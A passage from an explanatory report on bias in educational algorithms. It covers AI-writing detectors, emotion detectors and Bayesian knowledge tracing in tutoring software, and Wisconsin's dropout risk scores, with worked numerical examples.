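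Other differences don't fit a simple pattern of disadvantage. Most detectors flagged Asian and Pacific Islander students more often than others and Black students less often, and several flagged students from better-off families more often than students from poor families. Stowe and colleagues set each threshold so that false accusations were about as common as misses. That allows far too many false accusations for misconduct cases, so the gaps could be larger or smaller at a realistic threshold.

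Detectors can also be more accurate on English learners' writing than on native speakers'. Li and Wan tested ten detectors on 5,138 essays from a collection of Asian learners' English and on machine-written essays imitating the same kinds of writer. The accuracy of all ten varied with proficiency. Binoculars was right about 95% of the time for most groups of learners but only 90% for native speakers. Accuracy reflects both false accusations and machine-written essays that go undetected, and the collection had only 73 native writers, so this result does not show that native speakers faced more false accusations.

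Neither of these studies tested the big commercial products. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, found no significant bias against second-language writers in its own evaluation of submissions with at least 300 words, but it did find a significant gap on shorter texts. The company has an obvious interest in finding no bias.

### What a 1% error rate means

Turnitin reported an error rate of about 1% when it launched its detector. In a university of 20,000 honest students who each submit ten essays, that rate would produce 2,000 false accusations from 200,000 essays. If the errors fell at random, each student would have a 90.4% chance (0.99¹⁰) of avoiding an accusation on all ten essays, so about 1,900 students would face at least one. If the errors depended on writing style, fewer students would be accused, but more often, and in the extreme case 200 students would have every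 essay flagged.

Vanderbilt University did a similar calculation in 2023. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) reports that the university had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, so a 1% false-positive rate implied 750 false accusations, and it switched the detector off. The paper also cites a study that found no errors on 160 genuine assignments. A detector with a 1% error rate would still produce that result about one time in five.

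An overall rate of 1% can also hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 students write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 3% of their essays but only a third of 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 1%, but if the errors are random, about 26% of the second-language writers would be wrongly accused at least once, compared with 3% of the others.

The reliability of a flag depends on how many essays are machine-written. If machines wrote 10% of the 200,000 essays and the detector caught 80% of those, about one flag in ten would be false. If the share were only 1%, more than half of the flags would be false. A lecturer cannot tell from a flag alone which of these cases applies.

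Asking the lecturer to reread the essay may not help. In the study by Stowe and colleagues, three expert readers identified machine-written essays no better than chance, with accuracies between 45% and 53%, although they showed no significant bias against any group. Hao recommends looking for evidence outside the text, such as keystroke records that show pauses and revisions, and comparing coursework with supervised writing. That comparison is risky for second-language writers, because someone who spends longer correcting their English at home may produce noticeably weaker work in a timed exam.

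## Learning software that infers emotion and knowledge

Tutoring software assesses students while they are still working, whereas essay-marking software and AI detectors assess finished work. Some tutoring programs estimate what a student is feeling, and many estimate whether the student has learned a skill. Within seconds, they use these estimates to offer a hint, choose the next exercise or end practice on a skill. Errors are hard to notice because a student who moves on too soon has no wrong grade to appeal.

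### Emotion detectors

An emotion detector infers from a student's clicks whether the student is bored, confused, frustrated or concentrating. The labels used to train it usually come from people. In one widely used method, trained observers sit in a classroom, watch one student at a time and write down the emotion they see. Developers match each observation to the software's record of the same moment, such as the time since the last answer or the number of hints, and fit a model to predict the observer's label from that record. The model can then run in classrooms that have no observer.

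In 2014, Jaclyn Ocumpaugh and colleagues tested whether such detectors work for students unlike those who supplied the data. They built detectors of four emotional states for ASSISTments, a maths tutoring platform, from observations of urban, suburban and rural students in the northeastern United States. A detector built from one group did not work reliably for the others, and transfer was worst between rural students and the other two groups. Combining data from all three groups produced detectors that worked better across the whole population. Baker and Hawn cite the accompanying loss of accuracy within each group as their example of aggregation bias. That loss appears in all three groups when accuracy is measured by kappa, which scores yes-or-no decisions against chance. By a measure equivalent to AUC, the combined detector did as well for suburban students as the suburban one.

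An invented example shows how pooling can hurt everyone and why the two measures can disagree. Observers record 100 moments at each of two schools and see boredom in 20 at each school. The detector's only input is the length of the pause before a student answers. Students at School A usually answer quickly, so a 20-second pause is a sign of boredom. Teachers at School B tell students to work on paper first, so the same pause is normal there.

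| Pause before answering | Bored, School A | Bored, School B | Bored, both schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 seconds | 3 of 78 | 1 of 41 | 4 of 119 |
| 15 to 30 seconds | 5 of 8 | 1 of 31 | 6 of 39 |
| 30 to 45 seconds | 10 of 11 | 4 of 12 | 14 of 23 |
| Over 45 seconds | 2 of 3 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 19 |

A detector makes the fewest errors if it flags every row in which most students were bored. It would flag pauses over 15 seconds at School A, over 45 seconds at School B, and over 30 seconds when the developers pool the data.

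| Detector built from | Errors at School A | Errors at School B |
|---|---|---|
| School A | 8 | 41 |
| School B | 19 | 8 |
| Both schools | 10 | 12 |

The pooled detector misses 8 of the 20 bored students at School A, while the school's own detector misses 3. At School B, it raises 10 false alarms instead of 2. Recording ten times as many moments would produce the same 30-second compromise. To reduce these errors, the developers would have to tell the model which school a student attends, or give it an input that explains the difference, such as whether students work on paper.

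Kappa falls from 0.76 to 0.65 at School A and from 0.73 to 0.67 at School B. The AUC within each school stays the same because it depends only on whether bored students tend to pause longer than their classmates, which moving the threshold does not affect. Real detectors combine many inputs, so pooling can also change how they rank students.

Pooling does not always do much damage. Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) trained detectors on a year of data from 69,174 users of an online maths platform, grouped by demographics and by how they used the software. Detectors built from one group worked about as well on the others, although separate detectors for each group worked slightly better. The much larger number of students may explain the better result. These groups may also have differed less in their habits than Ocumpaugh's rural and urban students did.

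The result also depends on which groups researchers compare. Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, asked users of a maths tutor to describe themselves in their own words. The confusion detector worked better for boys than for girls, and worse for West African students. The accuracy of the boredom, concentration and confusion detectors also varied with how students described themselves as learners, information that school databases don't record.

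### Observers from another country

Like the studies of essay marking, these comparisons rely on human labels. *The Importance of Socio-Cultural Differences for Annotating and Detecting the Affective States* (Okur, Aslan and colleagues, 2019) tested how much such labels depend on who assigns them. Five experts from Turkey and five from the United States labelled the same 14 hours of recordings of ten ninth-grade students in Turkey, choosing between satisfied, bored and confused.

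The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.585 among the Turkish experts and 0.472 among the Americans, but only 0.379 among all ten. This lower figure suggests that the two countries' experts saw different things in the same faces and movements. If the Americans had only been less consistent, the figure for all ten would have fallen between the other two. Keeping only the three most consistent experts from each country raised agreement within each country, but agreement across the two countries barely changed, at 0.400.

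Okur and colleagues then trained detectors on each country's majority labels. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of bored moments a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right. During lessons, a detector based on clicks and performance scored 0.88 for boredom with the Turkish labels and 0.59 with the American ones. For satisfaction, it scored 0.42 with the Turkish labels and 0.58 with the American ones.

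It is safer to conclude that the choice of observers changed what the detector learned than that the Turkish experts were right about boredom. The scores measure agreement with the labels, not with what the students felt, and F1 tends to be higher for a state that the labels record often. Ten students are also too few to separate the effect of culture from the habits of individuals. A company that hired only the American experts would have found that they agreed moderately with one another, and would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Asking the students would provide a second opinion, though people of different ages and cultures may also report their feelings differently.

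### Why the data come from convenient schools

Emotion labels are expensive to collect because an observer has to travel to the school and sit through lessons, or the school has to allow cameras and several people have to label every hour of video. Researchers therefore tend to work with teachers who already use the software, in nearby schools willing to admit them. The result is a convenience sample, which tends to leave out the same places that are missing from other educational data.

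Software that estimates students' knowledge doesn't need a human observer, because it marks each answer itself. But the answers come only from schools that have the software and enough computers to run it. Baker and Hawn point out that the technology can therefore work less well for students who already have less access to it.

Convenience samples also lead to evaluation bias. In the invented example, developers who could visit only School A would measure 8 errors in 100 and never learn about the 41 in 100 at School B. According to Baker and Hawn, many papers in educational data mining do not report which populations the researchers tested their models on, so a school often cannot tell whether its students resemble the students in those tests.

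### Knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing is a running estimate of whether a student has mastered a skill. The classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, dates from 1994 and is still common in tutoring software. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not, and normally that nobody forgets. Four numbers describe each skill:

- *k*₀, the chance that a student knows it at the start
- *t*, the chance of learning it during one exercise
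- *g*, the chance of guessing the right answer without knowing it
- *s*, the chance of slipping, which means getting the answer wrong despite knowing it

Let *k* be the current estimate that the student knows the skill. A right answer can come from a student who knows the skill and does not slip, or from one who doesn't know it and guesses. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is the first possibility's share of the total:

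after a right answer, *k*′ = *k*(1 − *s*) / [*k*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *k*)*g*]

after a wrong answer, *k*′ = *ks* / [*ks* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *g*)]

The student may also have learned the skill from the exercise, so the software adds that chance before the next one:

next *k* = *k*′ + (1 − *k*′)*t*

Practice ends when *k* passes a threshold, typically 0.95.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, used this model to study what happens when students learn at different speeds. They simulated slow learners, who had a 5% chance of learning a skill at each exercise, and fast learners, who had a 30% chance. Both groups started with no knowledge and had guess and slip rates of 20%. Fitting one model to a mix of 200 slow and fast learners gave *k*₀ = 0.071, *t* = 0.096, *g* = 0.209 and *s* = 0.203.

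With these numbers, a right first answer raises the estimate from 0.071 to (0.071 × 0.797)/(0.071 × 0.797 + 0.929 × 0.209), or 0.226. Adding the chance of learning gives 0.226 + 0.774 × 0.096, or 0.300. The table continues the calculation for a student who answers right, wrong and right. Its last column shows the result for the same three answers using a slow learner's true numbers.

| Answer | Estimate before | After the answer | After the chance of learning | Slow learner's true figure |
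|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7.1% | 22.6% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| Wrong | 30.0% | 9.9% | 18.6% | 6.2% |
| Right | 18.6% | 46.5% | 51.6% | 25.0% |

If the student also gets the next two exercises right, the mixed model's estimate reaches 95.1% and practice ends. For a slow learner with that record, the true probability of having learned the skill is 86%, so about one in seven such students would stop practising without having learned it.

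### One model for fast and slow learners

The cause is aggregation bias again. The mixed model's learning rate lies between the two real ones, so the model probably overestimates how much slow learners have progressed. Corbett and Anderson, who invented the method, noticed in 1994 that it overestimated weaker students in this way.

Doroudi and Brunskill measured the effect on 5,000 simulated learners of each kind. They also tested a simpler rule, used by some learning platforms, that ends practice after a fixed number of right answers in a row. "Extra exercises" are those students did after they had learned the skill.

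| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners who had not learned | Fast learners who had not learned | Extra exercises, slow | Extra exercises, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed model | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| A true model for each kind | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

The 5.5% failure rate among slow learners is barely above the 5% expected with a 95% threshold, and the adaptive software was far fairer than giving everyone the same amount of practice. A school that assigned a fixed number of exercises would have to give each student about 46 unnecessary ones to make the gap between slow and fast learners that small. But small gaps accumulate over a course. If a course covers 20 skills and the failures are independent, 68% of slow learners will finish with at least one skill unlearned,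 compared with 6% of fast learners.

Using separate models for fast and slow learners nearly closes the knowledge gap between them, as long as the software can identify the slow learners. Raising the mastery threshold, or requiring five right answers in a row, also closes the gap but roughly doubles the unnecessary practice. Doroudi and Brunskill define a fair outcome as everyone reaching the same level of knowledge, however long it takes. That definition leaves out the time students spend, which matters in a school year of fixed length.

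### When the model has the wrong form

Separate models work in that simulation because the simulated students learn exactly as Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes, in a single jump from not knowing to knowing. Doroudi and Brunskill next simulated students who improve gradually. After *i* exercises, such a student answers correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* + *γi*))

where *θ* is the student's starting ability and *γ* the speed of improvement, 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones.

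When Bayesian knowledge tracing classified these students as having mastered the skill, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next exercise right and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting a separate model to each group lowered these chances to 45% and 56%, which left the gap at 11 percentage points, and both groups stopped practising even earlier.

The fitted slip rates help explain the early stopping. A student who improves gradually keeps making some mistakes for a long time. The model has no state for partial knowledge, so the fitting process treats those mistakes as slips. For slow learners, it set the slip rate at 44.8%, which means that a student who has "mastered" the skill would be expected to get only about 55% of exercises right. Requiring 95% certainty that a student has reached this state therefore doesn't prevent practice from ending too early.

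When the gradual model was also used for the tracing, with each student's ability and speed re-estimated after every answer, both kinds of learner reached about 95% correct. It also did well on the students who learn in a single jump, of whom at most 0.2% left too early, but the slow learners among them did 19.4 unnecessary exercises each, twice as many as the fast ones. All these students were simulated, so the results show how the unfairness can arise but not how large it is in classrooms.

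### Recent work on real students' records

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 looked for such errors in data from real students. The studies described here tested models and corrections on stored records or in simulators, not in software that students were using.

Stinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, examined records of 8,549 users of MATHia, a maths tutor used in American schools. They compared roughly the weakest quarter of readers with the rest, using reading ability that another model had estimated from each user's first few interactions. In 2021–22, the weaker readers got 68.7% of first answers right and the other students 77.6%. The knowledge-tracing model's average predictions were 70.8% and 75.2%, too high for the weaker readers and too low for the others.

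The model therefore overestimated the weaker readers and underestimated everyone else, which is consistent with the simulations. Stinar and colleagues nevertheless describe a bias towards predicting lower knowledge for weaker readers, because they also applied statistical parity, under which any difference in predictions between groups is unfair. Raising the weaker readers' predictions to equalise the groups would have made the overestimate worse. The predictions differed much more on some individual skills, including by 26 percentage points on one involving exponents. The researchers suggest modelling reading as a separate skill, so that the software can distinguish students who cannot do the maths from those who cannot read the question.

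They also cite a study in which students learned significantly more when the mastery threshold was lower, because they reached more topics. More practice is therefore not necessarily fairer to a student who is behind.

Newer knowledge tracing uses neural networks, which learn patterns from long sequences of answers instead of estimating four numbers per skill. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on 15.9 million answers from Eedi, an online maths platform. All four were less accurate for students who qualified for free school meals or similar support. The gap in AUC was 1.8 percentage points for three models and 2.3 for the most accurate one. That model's overall AUC was about four points higher than the others', so poorer students almost certainly got better predictions from it too, although they gained slightly less than their classmates.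 Economic data were missing for 71% of students, so the gap among them is unknown.

Dang and colleagues also tested the models on coursework from Britain's Open University. Predictions were less accurate for women when "success" meant a mark of at least 70, but the difference was not significant when it meant at least 60. One standard correction gives some students' answers more weight in training, and another discourages the network from storing information that reveals a student's group. These corrections barely changed the gaps on either data set, except in one case where a correction ruined the model's accuracy.

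Another gap affects students who are new to the software. Zhang, Guo and Li (2026), in *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich*, sorted 2,678 middle-school students into ten groups by how much they had practised. One neural network's lowest AUC for any group was 0.48, no better than chance. Adding evidence from students' conversations with a chatbot, and adjusting how much the model relied on it, raised the lowest figure to 0.57, which is still poor. A more cautious approach is to have the software withhold uncertain predictions. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), such a system withheld predictions about equally often for boys and girls, but more often for older students, probably because their maths was harder.

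Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, argue that equal predictions are the wrong goal for a tutor. If one group really is behind, a model that predicts the same average for both will overestimate that group. The software will then offer its students less help, set exercises that are too hard and end their practice too soon. The paper gives the smallest possible increase in error from removing the gap:

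added error = *p*₀*p*₁Δ²/*R*²

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the two groups' shares of the students, Δ is the gap that the best model predicts, and *R*² is the share of the variation in group membership that the model's inputs explain. If the groups are the same size, the gap is 10 percentage points and *R*² is 0.2, the average squared error rises by at least 0.0125. Although this increase looks small, the errors shift each group's predictions in a consistent direction.

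Hounzinhin and colleagues simulated a tutor and found that removing the group signal mattered less than the amount of help available and the tutor's objective. Setting a minimum level of knowledge for each group prevented the tutor from narrowing the gap by letting the stronger group fall back. Giving extra help to the group that was behind worked just as well.

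## Wisconsin's dropout risk scores

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated whether students as young as eleven would finish high school on time. The state's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) began piloting it in 2012 and withdrew the scores in 2023. By then, an internal state analysis and an academic evaluation had both found that the system's errors differed by race, though apparently in opposite directions.

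About 90% of Wisconsin's students graduate on time, one of the highest rates in the United States, but the rate varies widely between groups. In 2022, it was 94% for White students, 82% for Hispanic students and 71% for Black students, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). In 2011, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (DPI) asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. Governor Scott Walker rejected the plan and cut nearly $800 million of state funding from public schools, and DPI turned instead to predicting which students were likely to drop out. About 6,000 students were dropping out each year, mostly in the last two years of high school. These students typically show signs of trouble in the middle grades, when schools still have time to help, according to DPI's *Dropout Early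 Warning System (DEWS)* fact sheet.

### How DEWS scored students

The model predicted whether students would graduate within four years of starting high school, so late graduates counted as failures. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) lists the model's more than 40 inputs. Some were about the student, such as race, gender, disability, attendance, test scores, suspensions, changes of school and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price lunches. Others were about the student's year group, such as its average test scores and the share of its students who were not White.

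Schools could easily miss that race was an input. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the help page for staff who looked up the scores, listed attendance, suspensions, moves and test scores, along with "a combination of student demographic attributes" that it did not name. The Markup found that the department's guide to acting on the scores did not mention race, gender or lunch status as inputs either.

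Every year, DPI fitted new models for each grade using the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew. Those students had to have reached graduation age, so the model for eighth graders in 2020–21 used data from students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. This assumed that a low test score or a month of absences still predicted dropping out as it had up to nine years earlier. The state had not held its 2020 exams because of the pandemic, so DPI also used older test scores for the 2020–21 eighth graders, from sixth grade instead of seventh.

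DEWS tried dozens of algorithms and kept those that performed best, according to developer's notes from the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction. It judged them by the ROC curve, which plots the dropouts a model finds against its false alarms at every possible threshold (Knowles, 2015, *Of Needles and Haystacks*). This method rewards only good ranking, so a chosen model may put students in the right order and still give all of them probabilities that are far too low. DEWS turned out to have this fault. The area under its ROC curve (AUC) was 0.80 for about 215,000 eighth graders, a little below the 0.86 that Knowles had estimated.

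Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) gave each student a score from 0 to 100. It told schools that a score of 60 meant 60% of similar past students had graduated on time. Each score had a margin of error, which was about 3 points for nearly everyone. DPI labelled students high risk, shown in red, if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, which usually meant a score below about 75.5. Students were low risk, shown in green, if their score minus the margin was above 78.5. The rest were moderate risk, shown in yellow.

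DPI chose the threshold of 78.5 to balance the number of students in each category, and schools could set a different one. Each year, about 11% of students were labelled high risk and 6% moderate risk. Counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth graders to look at first.

### What "wrong three-quarters of the time" means

When DPI tested DEWS in 2021, 97% of the students the system predicted would graduate on time did so. So did 74% of the students it predicted would not, and this error rate became the best-known fact about the system.

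Both numbers need to be compared with the base rate. About 90% of students graduate on time, so predicting that every student will do so would be right about 90% of the time. DEWS clearly helped identify students at risk, since 26% of those it predicted would not graduate on time did not, compared with 3% of those it predicted would and about 10% of all students.

The 74% also sounds worse than it is because DPI gave the high-risk label to some students who would probably graduate. By DPI's definition, a student with a score of 70 had a 70% chance of graduating, but still got the label. Even if the scores had been perfectly accurate, most of the flagged students who scored between 50 and 75 would have graduated.

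DEWS's designers chose to err toward false alarms, and said they would accept 25 for each dropout found. With 74% of its flags wrong, DEWS produced fewer than three per dropout found. The designers' ratio is too high to describe a whole list of students, since flagging everyone in Wisconsin would produce only about nine false alarms for each student who did not graduate on time. It makes more sense as a rule for adding one more student to the list, which would mean flagging anyone with at least a 1 in 26 chance, or about 4%, of not graduating on time.

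DPI's threshold was much stricter than that, and DEWS missed many students. Perdomo and colleagues report that nearly 97% of low-risk students, 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students graduated on time. Given the size of each category, these rates imply that DEWS labelled only about half of the students who failed to graduate on time as high risk, and more than a third as low risk.

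### Two findings about race

Todd Feathers, a reporter for The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, obtained DPI's internal studies under Wisconsin's open-records law. He asked for validation studies of every predictive tool the department used (Feathers, 2021, *Agency predictive model documentation (Department of Public Instruction)*). DPI sent records on DEWS and a related system that predicted college and career readiness, after removing figures for groups of fewer than 20 students.

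Feathers's April 2023 investigation, *False Alarm*, reported that DPI's own 2021 analysis had found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students. On this evidence, DEWS underestimated Black students' chances of graduating.

Perdomo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tested calibration by grouping eighth graders by score and counting how many in each group had graduated on time. The scores were too low for everyone, but they understated White students' chances more. Among students whose true graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of about 0.35 and all other students had scores of about 0.6. The pattern held at every level of risk. A school that helped the students with the lowest scores first would reach these White students before the others, although both groups had the same one-in-five risk of not graduating on time.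 DEWS also tended to place students with disabilities and students from poor families later in the order for help than classmates at equal risk.

If the scores were most pessimistic about White students, flags on White students should have been wrong more often than flags on Black students. Both findings can still be true if DPI calculated its false alarm rate as a share of all students who graduated, not of the students DEWS flagged. An invented example shows how, using 1,000 students in each group and graduation rates close to Wisconsin's. For simplicity, every flagged student has a score of either 0.35 or 0.6.

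| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
| Score of 0.35 | 30, of whom 24 graduate (80%) | 300, of whom 150 graduate (50%) |
| Score of 0.6 | 50, of whom 45 graduate (90%) | 275, of whom 220 graduate (80%) |
| Flagged as high risk | 80 | 575 |
| False alarms | 69 | 370 |
| False alarms as a share of flagged students | 86% | 64% |
| False alarms as a share of graduates | 7% | 49% |

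At either score, White students are more likely to graduate than Black students, as Perdomo and colleagues found, so flags on White students are wrong more often. But the model flags a much larger share of Black students, so it wrongly flags 49% of Black graduates, compared with 7% of White graduates. This 42-point gap is the same as in DPI's analysis. In a state with eight White students for every Black student, 76% of all these flags would be wrong, close to the 74% that DPI measured.

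This explanation is an inference. The state did not release the figures behind its analysis, and The Markup describes the false alarm rate as the share of students predicted not to graduate who did graduate. That description is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In 2019–20, 75% of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time, and the rate among those flagged must have been lower if the scores were at all predictive for them. A gap of 42 points would then mean that at most 33% of flagged White students graduated. Yet Perdomo and colleagues found that White students with scores as low as 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. The two analyses may have covered different years, and Perdomo and colleagues compared White students with all others, including Asian and Hispanic students, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a discrepancy.

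If flagged students get extra help, the ranking does more harm than the false alarms, because Black students wait behind White students with no greater need. The false alarms do more harm if people expect less of students who are flagged. In the example, half of the Black students who go on to graduate would face those lower expectations.

Correcting the scores would fix the ranking but not the gap in false alarms. Suppose DPI adjusted every score in the example to match the true graduation rate. The White students with scores of 0.35 and the Black students with scores of 0.6 would all move to 0.8 and become moderate risk. Only the 300 Black students with a 50% chance of graduating would still be high risk. Half of them would graduate, so 20% of Black graduates and no White graduates would get a false alarm. This conflict between calibration and equal error rates arises whenever base rates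 differ.

### What schools did with the labels

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) recommended that schools act first on high-risk students, but let the schools decide how to help. The Markup surveyed the state's more than 400 districts, and 38% of the 80 that responded used the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues found that about two-thirds of districts logged on to see the scores at least once a year. The two figures may differ partly because of which districts answered the survey, and partly because a district can look at scores without acting on them. Districts with lower graduation rates tended to log on more.

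Several educators told The Markup that they had little training. Sara Croney, who ran one district, said the state gave her staff the data and left them to work out what to do with it. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. This is a clear case of deployment bias, because DEWS estimated the chance that a student would graduate late or not at all and did not measure violence.

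The students Feathers interviewed had not known that the scores existed. In *We're Not Living a Predicted Life*, Townsend (2023) and her schoolmate Maurice Newton object to the state labelling students when it could be improving their schools. Both were Black students at Cudahy High School, near Milwaukee. Townsend recalls that a counsellor would not recommend her for Advanced Placement classes after a difficult year, and that she applied only because Newton and her parents encouraged her. DEWS probably did not influence that advice, since Cudahy's staff told The Markup that they had not known about the predictions. But the episode shows how much one adult's low expectations can matter, and a red label could create the same expectations in a counsellor who has never met the student.

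DPI defended the labels as a way to get resources to the students who needed them most. PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023) quotes a spokesperson's statement that she wished schools did not need a label "to open those doors". This defence depends on whether the labels did bring students more resources.

### Whether the high-risk label helped

Comparing the graduation rates of high-risk and other students cannot show whether the label helps, because the high-risk students were already less likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues instead used regression discontinuity, which compares students just above and just below the threshold of 78.5. Two students whose scores, with the margin of error added, are 78.4 and 78.6 are practically identical, but the first is labelled high risk and the second moderate risk. If the label leads to effective help,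 students just below the threshold should graduate at a higher rate than the general trend would predict.

To measure the jump, the researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the threshold:

graduation rate = *a* + *b*(*u* − 78.5) + *D*[*j* + *d*(*u* − 78.5)]

Here *u* is the score plus the margin, and *D* is 1 for students with the high-risk label and 0 for the others. The numbers *b* and *d* allow the two lines to have different slopes. At the threshold, *u* − 78.5 is zero, so the gap between the lines is *j*, the effect of the label.

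The method works only if nothing else changes at the threshold. The researchers found no sign of scores bunching on one side, and students on the two sides had similar attendance, family income and race. They included only districts that had logged on to the system.

Their main estimate, based on students within 1 point of the threshold, was a rise in graduation of 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −2 to 11.6). They also tried narrower and wider ranges.

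| Distance from the threshold | Students | Estimated effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 | −4 to +15.5 |
| Up to 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2 to +11.6 |
| Up to 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to +7.3 |

A 5-point rise would be a large benefit, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no benefit, because the interval includes zero for every range. Perdomo and colleagues consider the result largely insensitive to the range chosen. However, the estimate halves when the range doubles, which is a reason not to put much weight on the 5-point figure.

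The study was also too small to settle the question. Judging by the width of the main interval, if the label raised graduation by 5 points, a study of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. The estimates for the students DEWS most needed to help were smaller but even less certain, at 1.8 points for students who were not White and 2.8 for those who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches.

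Regression discontinuity also provides little evidence about students far from the threshold. A student with a score of 30 might have benefited much more from a flag, or might have been so obviously in trouble that teachers learned nothing new from it. A second test checked whether a student's DEWS score and label helped to predict graduation after accounting for all the inputs. They did not, as would be expected if the labels had not changed anything. That test relies on small differences between each year's models, so it may have missed a real effect.

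The press reported a firmer conclusion, based on an earlier, more negative draft of the paper. In April 2023, The Markup wrote that DEWS "has had no effect on graduation rates" for high-risk students, and Feathers told PBS Wisconsin in May that the data showed no impact. In the version released in September, Perdomo and colleagues write that DEWS may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but they cannot rule out zero effect. García Mathewson (2023) used the more cautious wording that month in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*.

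Trials of other early warning systems give little reason to expect a large effect. In one trial described by Perdomo and colleagues, researchers randomly assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to adopt such a system. After a year, the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on suspensions or the number of students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Predictions can do more when the help that follows is well defined. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts DEWS with a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points.

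### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on every input and another only on facts about students' schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 students whose records they hadn't used in training. Of the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time for the full model and 68% for the school and district model.

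The full model was better at finding students who would not graduate, but the researchers argue that this would not change the number helped. Suppose tutoring raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless that chance is already close to 100%. Tutoring 4,400 students, or 11% of the test group, would then produce 220 more graduates whichever list a school used.

The argument depends on help working equally well for everyone on both lists. Tutoring might instead help only students who would otherwise not graduate, and get one in eight of them to graduate. The full model's list contains about 1,716 such students and the school-based list about 1,408, so tutoring would produce about 215 extra graduates from the first and 176 from the second. Individual scores would then be worth having. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that help may work better for students on the school-based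 list, who had better attendance and test scores and may have needed less help to graduate. Nobody knows which assumption is right, since there is no good evidence on which students the help worked for.

School and district data predict dropout so well in Wisconsin because the state is highly segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. More than two-thirds of the students at those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. The researchers warn against assuming the same approach would work in a place as different as New York City.

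Aiming help at schools avoids labelling individual students and requires no record of each child's suspensions. It also allows for help that cannot be given to one student at a time, such as smaller classes. Because a school's circumstances change slowly, the state could direct money to it when children first enrol, years before DEWS would have scored them.

The main drawback of the school-based list is that it can miss struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of the students in the test were not on the list even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students' schools have fewer students at risk, so staff are more likely to have time for them. That may be true on average, but a school could still overlook a student who needs help.

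The approach also leaves race in the model indirectly, because the school and district data include the share of students who are not White, which in a segregated state is a strong proxy for an individual student's race. But two students at the same school can no longer get different scores because one is Black and the other White.

### The end of DEWS

That difference also matters legally. In September 2023, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-rights group, used DEWS as an example in a report on discrimination against students. The report's lead author, Kristin Woelfel, told García Mathewson that a government's use of race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts is clearly a compelling interest, but it is a weak justification for using race if the system does not prevent any. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union recommended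 using aggregate data wherever it would be sufficient. DPI said it had been hearing concerns for some time and was considering changes.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (DPI) withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. It told districts by letter that it was pausing DEWS and the college and career system to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs. The letter did not mention race, accuracy or the investigation, so the timing is the only evidence that the criticism caused the decision. DPI told districts to keep using local data to prevent dropouts, which left each district to decide who was at risk, with no statewide check on whether its decisions were fairer than the scores. In August 2026, DPI was still evaluating the system's future, according to the DEWS help page.

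## Nevada's use of risk scores to fund schools

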